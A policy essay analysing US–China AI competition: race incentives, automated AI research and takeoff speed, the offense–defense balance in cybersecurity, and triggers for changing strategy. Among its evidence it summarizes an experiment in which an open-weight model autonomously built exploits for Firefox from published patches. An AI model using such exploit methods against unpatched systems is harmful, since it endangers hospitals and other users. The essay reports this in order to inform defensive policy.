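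What officials emphasize may matter as much as how often they mention a race. In Root's models, the prospect of "wonder weapons" or a first strike makes the United States and China compete harder. Shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment can make cooperation worthwhile. Talk of a decisive advantage therefore pushes both countries toward the more competitive game, as well as making an attack more tempting.

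How much damage a speech can do depends on how much the state hearing it fears being left behind. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, a state will hold back if it is at least about 11% sure that its rival will too, so a speech that lowers its confidence from 80% to 70% doesn't change its decision. If the state feared being left behind enough to need 72% confidence, the same speech would start a race.

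### AI that speeds up AI research

A leader that uses AI to do its research may turn a slow takeoff into a fast one. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal warns that if AI can rapidly improve itself, the gap between the leading AI powers and their followers could widen until the followers can never catch up.

When AI improves faster, a lead of the same length becomes more valuable, as the earlier figures for a three-month lead showed. Governments that hardly cared about a lead of a few months would then have much more reason to race.

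Automated research would also make export controls more effective. According to AI Frontiers, a shortage of chips has affected China's ability to run models for many users more than its ability to train them. A laboratory that replaces researchers with AI has to run thousands of copies of the AI, so the shortage would start to limit research itself. On Gan's assumption, 16 times as many chips would make research four times as fast. The new American rules would then matter more than the present six-month gap suggests, unless China had built enough chips of its own by then.

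### Defenses that shift the balance

A strategy can also change its conditions for the better. Sullivan and Feldman suggest that if the United States reached superintelligence shortly before anyone else, it could use that time to strengthen its own and its allies' defenses. A government can start strengthening defenses much earlier, by paying hospitals and water companies to replace software that nobody can repair.

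In the earlier example, open-weight models arrived five months before defenders were ready. If the government cut the preparation time from nine months to four, defenders would be ready when the models arrived. Open release, which backfires where attack is easier, might then become the better choice. The order matters because releasing models before the repairs does harm that later repairs cannot undo.

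A rival's reaction usually doesn't undermine a defensive strategy. If China copies an American method for repairing software, American hospitals are no less safe. Protection against nuclear retaliation is the exception, because a country that no longer fears a counterattack can attack more freely. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses by treaty in 1972 partly for that reason.

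### How large an effect has to be

A side effect changes which strategy is best only if it lowers the leading strategy's expected score by more than its lead over the next best. Suppose the leading strategy is ahead by m points and would lose d points if it brought on a worse regime. The next best strategy becomes the better choice once the chance of bringing on that regime exceeds m ÷ d. The table applies this rule to the scores in the worked example, assuming that the second strategy leaves the regime unchanged. R1 is the regime where a responsible leader has a long lead, takeoff is fast and attack has the advantage.

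| Starting regime | Best strategy | Next best | Margin | Loss if R3 follows | Chance that reverses the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Race (70) | Halt (50) | 20 | 45 | 44% |
| R2 | Open release (85) | Carry on (70) | 15 | 75 | 20% |

Open release in R2 has the highest score in the example, but less than half as large a chance of a bad side effect is enough to overturn the case for it. To justify release, its supporters need to be at least 80% sure that it won't help bring about a fast takeoff in which attackers have the advantage.

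The threshold can be much lower for someone who doesn't know the starting regime. At probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25% for R1, R2 and R3, racing beat halting by less than four points, so halting becomes the better choice if racing has more than a 12% chance of turning R1 or R2 into R3. A halt can have side effects too, such as an overhang, but moving from R1 to R3 lowers its score by only five points, compared with 45 for racing.

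## Signs that the conditions were misjudged, and the cost of switching

A strategy can change the conditions it was chosen for, so a government has to keep measuring them after it has chosen. In the essay that Kritik Bakış republished, Sullivan and Feldman want American intelligence agencies to track the pace of progress at the frontier, how quickly others replicate new capabilities, and changes in Chinese investment. They also want a plan ready for each of their eight worlds. Their scheme leaves out the offense–defense balance, which has to be measured separately.

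### Measuring the lead

Analysts usually measure the American lead over China by comparing the release dates of models with similar test scores. On this measure, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

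Newer estimates disagree more. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found on December 3 that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 93 days behind. Ahmed reports that the same model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which looks like a much wider gap. But that index had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

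China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a gap of about 3%, the smallest on record. Converting that gap into a lead in months requires knowing how fast the best scores are rising. At 1% a month, the lead would be three months. But when a test is nearly saturated, two models can score within 3% of each other even if one came out a year earlier.

Release dates can also understate the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that American companies often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. It therefore adds two months to its estimate of the lead, for a total of about nine months.

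The lead also depends on what the leader gives its rivals to copy. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work so closely. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese developers would go about that long without new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk's estimate relies on scarce evidence about distillation, and a government shouldn't plan as if it had 13 months.

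The next year may test how much copying has helped Chinese models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If Chinese models keep pace anyway, copying mattered less than ChinaTalk thinks. If they fall behind, the cause will be harder to identify, because the new American rule on remote access to chips took effect at about the same time.

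American companies' leads over one another are much shorter. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on Epoch's index in October, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. On November 9, Claude Fable 5.2 passed all three. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable also overtook Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index.

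The models' ranking also depends on the task. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives Fable 69.9% on a coding test, ahead of Astra's 65.5%, but Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable on a test of business work. Judging by released models, no American company could spend six months on safety and stay ahead of the other two. The United States might be able to spend that time and keep its lead, but only if it made all its leading companies slow down together.

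### Measuring takeoff speed

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete tasks about 12 hours long half the time. Its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so beyond that length it can't distinguish steady progress from a takeoff.

Epoch's index has more room to rise. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra, which had come out 67 days earlier. That gain works out to 27 points a year, about twice the 14 points a year that Epoch had measured since late 2024. But Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable's score is "just one data point".

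A real doubling of pace would take months to confirm, because it would lift scores above the old trend by 14 points a year. If a new leading model's score were as uncertain as Kimi K2.6's, about 5.5 points either way, the gap would take nearly five months to exceed that uncertainty. That is more than a quarter of Gan's 18-month takeoff.

High scores don't mean AI can do a researcher's job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it sets for its employees.

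Anthropic measures the automation of research more directly. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, but it has not found a sustained doubling in the pace of that work.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose AI takes over a share a of the work and does it k times as fast, while people do the rest at their old speed. Then:

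Overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − a) + a/k]

| Share of work AI does | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 3.1 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |

While AI does 26% of the work, the pace can't double, however fast the AI is. The pace can double only if AI does at least half the work, and each further increase in AI's share matters more. The share is therefore an earlier warning than the pace. If the share rises as much in the six months after August as it did in the six months before, it will pass half by about February 2027.

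The formula assumes that the work happens in sequence and that Anthropic's percentage is a share of working time, which it may not be. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work. A government would need an outside evaluator to repeat the measurement, preferably at several companies.

Data on chips suggest a somewhat slower takeoff than Gan's. He assumes that the chip supply doubles every six months, but Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months.

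### Measuring the offense–defense balance

In cybersecurity, a government should compare how long attackers need to exploit a flaw with how long defenders need to repair it. Attackers are getting faster. Software developers often publish a fix before it reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, used this method to break into six recent versions of the Firefox browser. Each attack cost about $1,000 and needed no human input. The same approach failed against Chrome.

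Open models trail restricted ones by varying amounts in tests of simulated network attacks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* summarizes a WIRED report on tests by the company Vals. A restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of its goals and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73%. In the harder scenario, which required moving from one company's network into another's, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek's met 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

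A joint government assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found a clearer gap, rating Kimi K3 significantly below the newest closed models at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK AI Security Institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at the upper end of the newer range. Easy tests probably hide some of the difference, since open and closed models can both pass them. Simulated networks also can't show how well a real company's security staff would respond.

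Defenders are also finding more flaws. OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox, according to PYMNTS. According to Mediafax's summary of a study, 13 large American firms with early access to Mythos disclosed about 36 more flaws per firm each month, on a base of 29. However, the increase was only about 40% compared with large firms outside China, and Anthropic had chosen which firms got access.

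A rising count of disclosed flaws can mean that defenders are catching up or that they are falling behind. Suppose a hospital can install 40 fixes a month, and its suppliers go from releasing 29 a month to releasing 65. The hospital used to keep up, but now its backlog grows by 25 fixes a month, and attackers can learn from each published fix where to look.

October 2026 brought so many critical software flaws that people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) cites a report that emergency responders were strained, but thinks this looks like "the system working". Better evidence would be the share of machines still unpatched 30 days after a fix comes out, and the time until the first attack. Governments could require large suppliers and hospitals to report both. Biology needs separate measurements, and the best laboratory trial in that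 field used models from mid-2025.

### How far each strategy can be undone

A government can easily correct some mistakes once it notices them, but others are permanent. The table lists the strategies from easiest to hardest to undo.

| Strategy | What people can undo | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual rules | Most of it: legislators can amend or repeal a law | The months that passed without a stronger rule |
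| Halt | Part: developers can start training again | A shorter lead and an overhang |
| Secrecy | Part: a developer can publish its results and admit evaluators | Rivals' suspicion, and any projects they began because of it |
| Racing | Little: the leader can slow down | Rivals' new projects, and know-how on both sides |
| Open release | Nothing already released, though the developer can hold back its next model | Every downloaded copy |
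| Attack on rivals | Nothing | Retaliation, hidden projects and lasting distrust |

Before taking a step it can't undo, a government should ask what it would learn by waiting. In the worked example, open release scored 85 in R2 (short lead, slow takeoff, strong defense). In R1 (long lead, fast takeoff, attack favored), it scored 20 and racing scored 70. If R2 is 80% likely, releasing now has an expected score of 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 20 = 72. Keeping the weights closed until the regime is clear, and then choosing the better strategy, has an expected score of 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 70 = 82, before subtracting any loss from the delay. Waiting is worthwhile if the delay lowers the score by less than 10 points. If the evidence would prevent only half of the mistaken releases, that limit falls to 5.

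A strategy that is easy to reverse can still be a bad choice. Repealing a weak law takes one vote, but if takeoff is fast, the government can't recover the year it spent relying on that law.

### Moving between cooperation, a race and a moratorium

The 2024 scheme that ranked cooperative development, strategic advantage and a global moratorium also covers how easily a government could switch from one to another.

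| From | To cooperation | To a race | To a moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | – | Possible | Fairly straightforward, by tightening existing controls |
| Race | Very hard | – | Very hard |
| Moratorium | Perhaps feasible, with a risk of overhang | Seems infeasible | – |

Cooperation is the most flexible strategy because it builds the reporting rules and inspectors that a moratorium would need, while still letting companies speed up. A race is hard to leave because it destroys the trust that both alternatives depend on. Under this scheme, cooperation is therefore the better choice when a government is unsure of its conditions. The scheme also implies that a failed moratorium could be worse than none if it slows the most careful developers the most.

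The claim that a moratorium can't become a race is less convincing. Governments might find it hard to plan such a change, but a moratorium could collapse into a race as soon as one country broke it. Cooperation's flexibility also has a drawback, because if either side can easily switch to racing, each has reason to doubt that the other will keep cooperating.

The cost of switching determines how much evidence a government needs. Suppose it is racing because it believed it was in R1, and now suspects R3 (short lead, fast takeoff, attack favored). Halting would gain 20 points in R3 and lose 20 in R1. Let p be the probability of R3, with R1 as the only alternative, and let K be the cost of switching, such as broken contracts and the time needed to negotiate with rivals. Switching is better only if:

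20p − 20(1 − p) > K, or p > (20 + K) / 40

To justify switching, the government must be more than 50% sure of R3 if the switching cost K is zero, 62.5% if K is 5, and 87.5% if K is 15. Once K reaches 20, even certainty doesn't justify switching. If K starts at 5 and the race adds a point to it each month, the evidence has to arrive, and officials have to act on it, within 15 months.

### A checklist for changing course

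The triggers below are judgments based on the earlier arguments, and a government could reasonably set them higher or lower. It should set them before adopting a strategy, because officials who have already spent money on a plan can usually find a reason to continue.

| Strategy | Observation that should trigger a change | What to change to | Latest point at which changing helps |
|---|---|---|---|
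| Racing | The leader has sped up for a year, but its lead in months has not grown | Wider adoption and stronger defenses if takeoff is slow; negotiated limits if it is fast | Before distrust makes a checkable agreement impossible |
| Open release | An open model can exploit flaws before most users install the fixes | Early access for defenders | Before publishing the next model's weights |
| Attack on rivals | A separate team finds a hidden project, a way to rebuild, a way to retaliate or a flaw in the leader's own AI | Bargaining from a partial advantage | Before the first attack |
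| Secrecy | Rivals suddenly stop publishing, or prepare to attack data centers | Published test results and outside evaluators | Before rivals decide that waiting is more dangerous than attacking |
| Halt by one leader | The remaining lead is only slightly longer than the safety work still to do | Careful development, or a halt that binds rivals | While the lead is still longer than the safety work |
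| Gradual rules | AI does half of the research at a leading company, or the pace of progress stays doubled for six months | A temporary stop under powers already in law | Before the last three months of takeoff |

The Firefox experiment nearly meets the trigger for open release. It shows that an open model can build attacks before fixes reach users, though only for one browser and in a controlled test. Nobody can withdraw GLM 5.3, but developers of stronger open models could give browser makers early access. Browser makers could also deliver fixes sooner after publishing them.

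The evidence on racing is less clear. American progress has sped up since late 2024, and the gap with China is still about seven months. That fits the trigger, but the gap might have shrunk if American companies had not sped up.

The trigger for gradual rules is a share above half, and Anthropic's 26% is about halfway there. If the share passes half by February 2027, New York's RAISE Act will have been in force for about a month, and the EU's first high-risk duties will still be ten months away. A legislature that wants the power to order a temporary stop would therefore need to start drafting the law before the share passes half.
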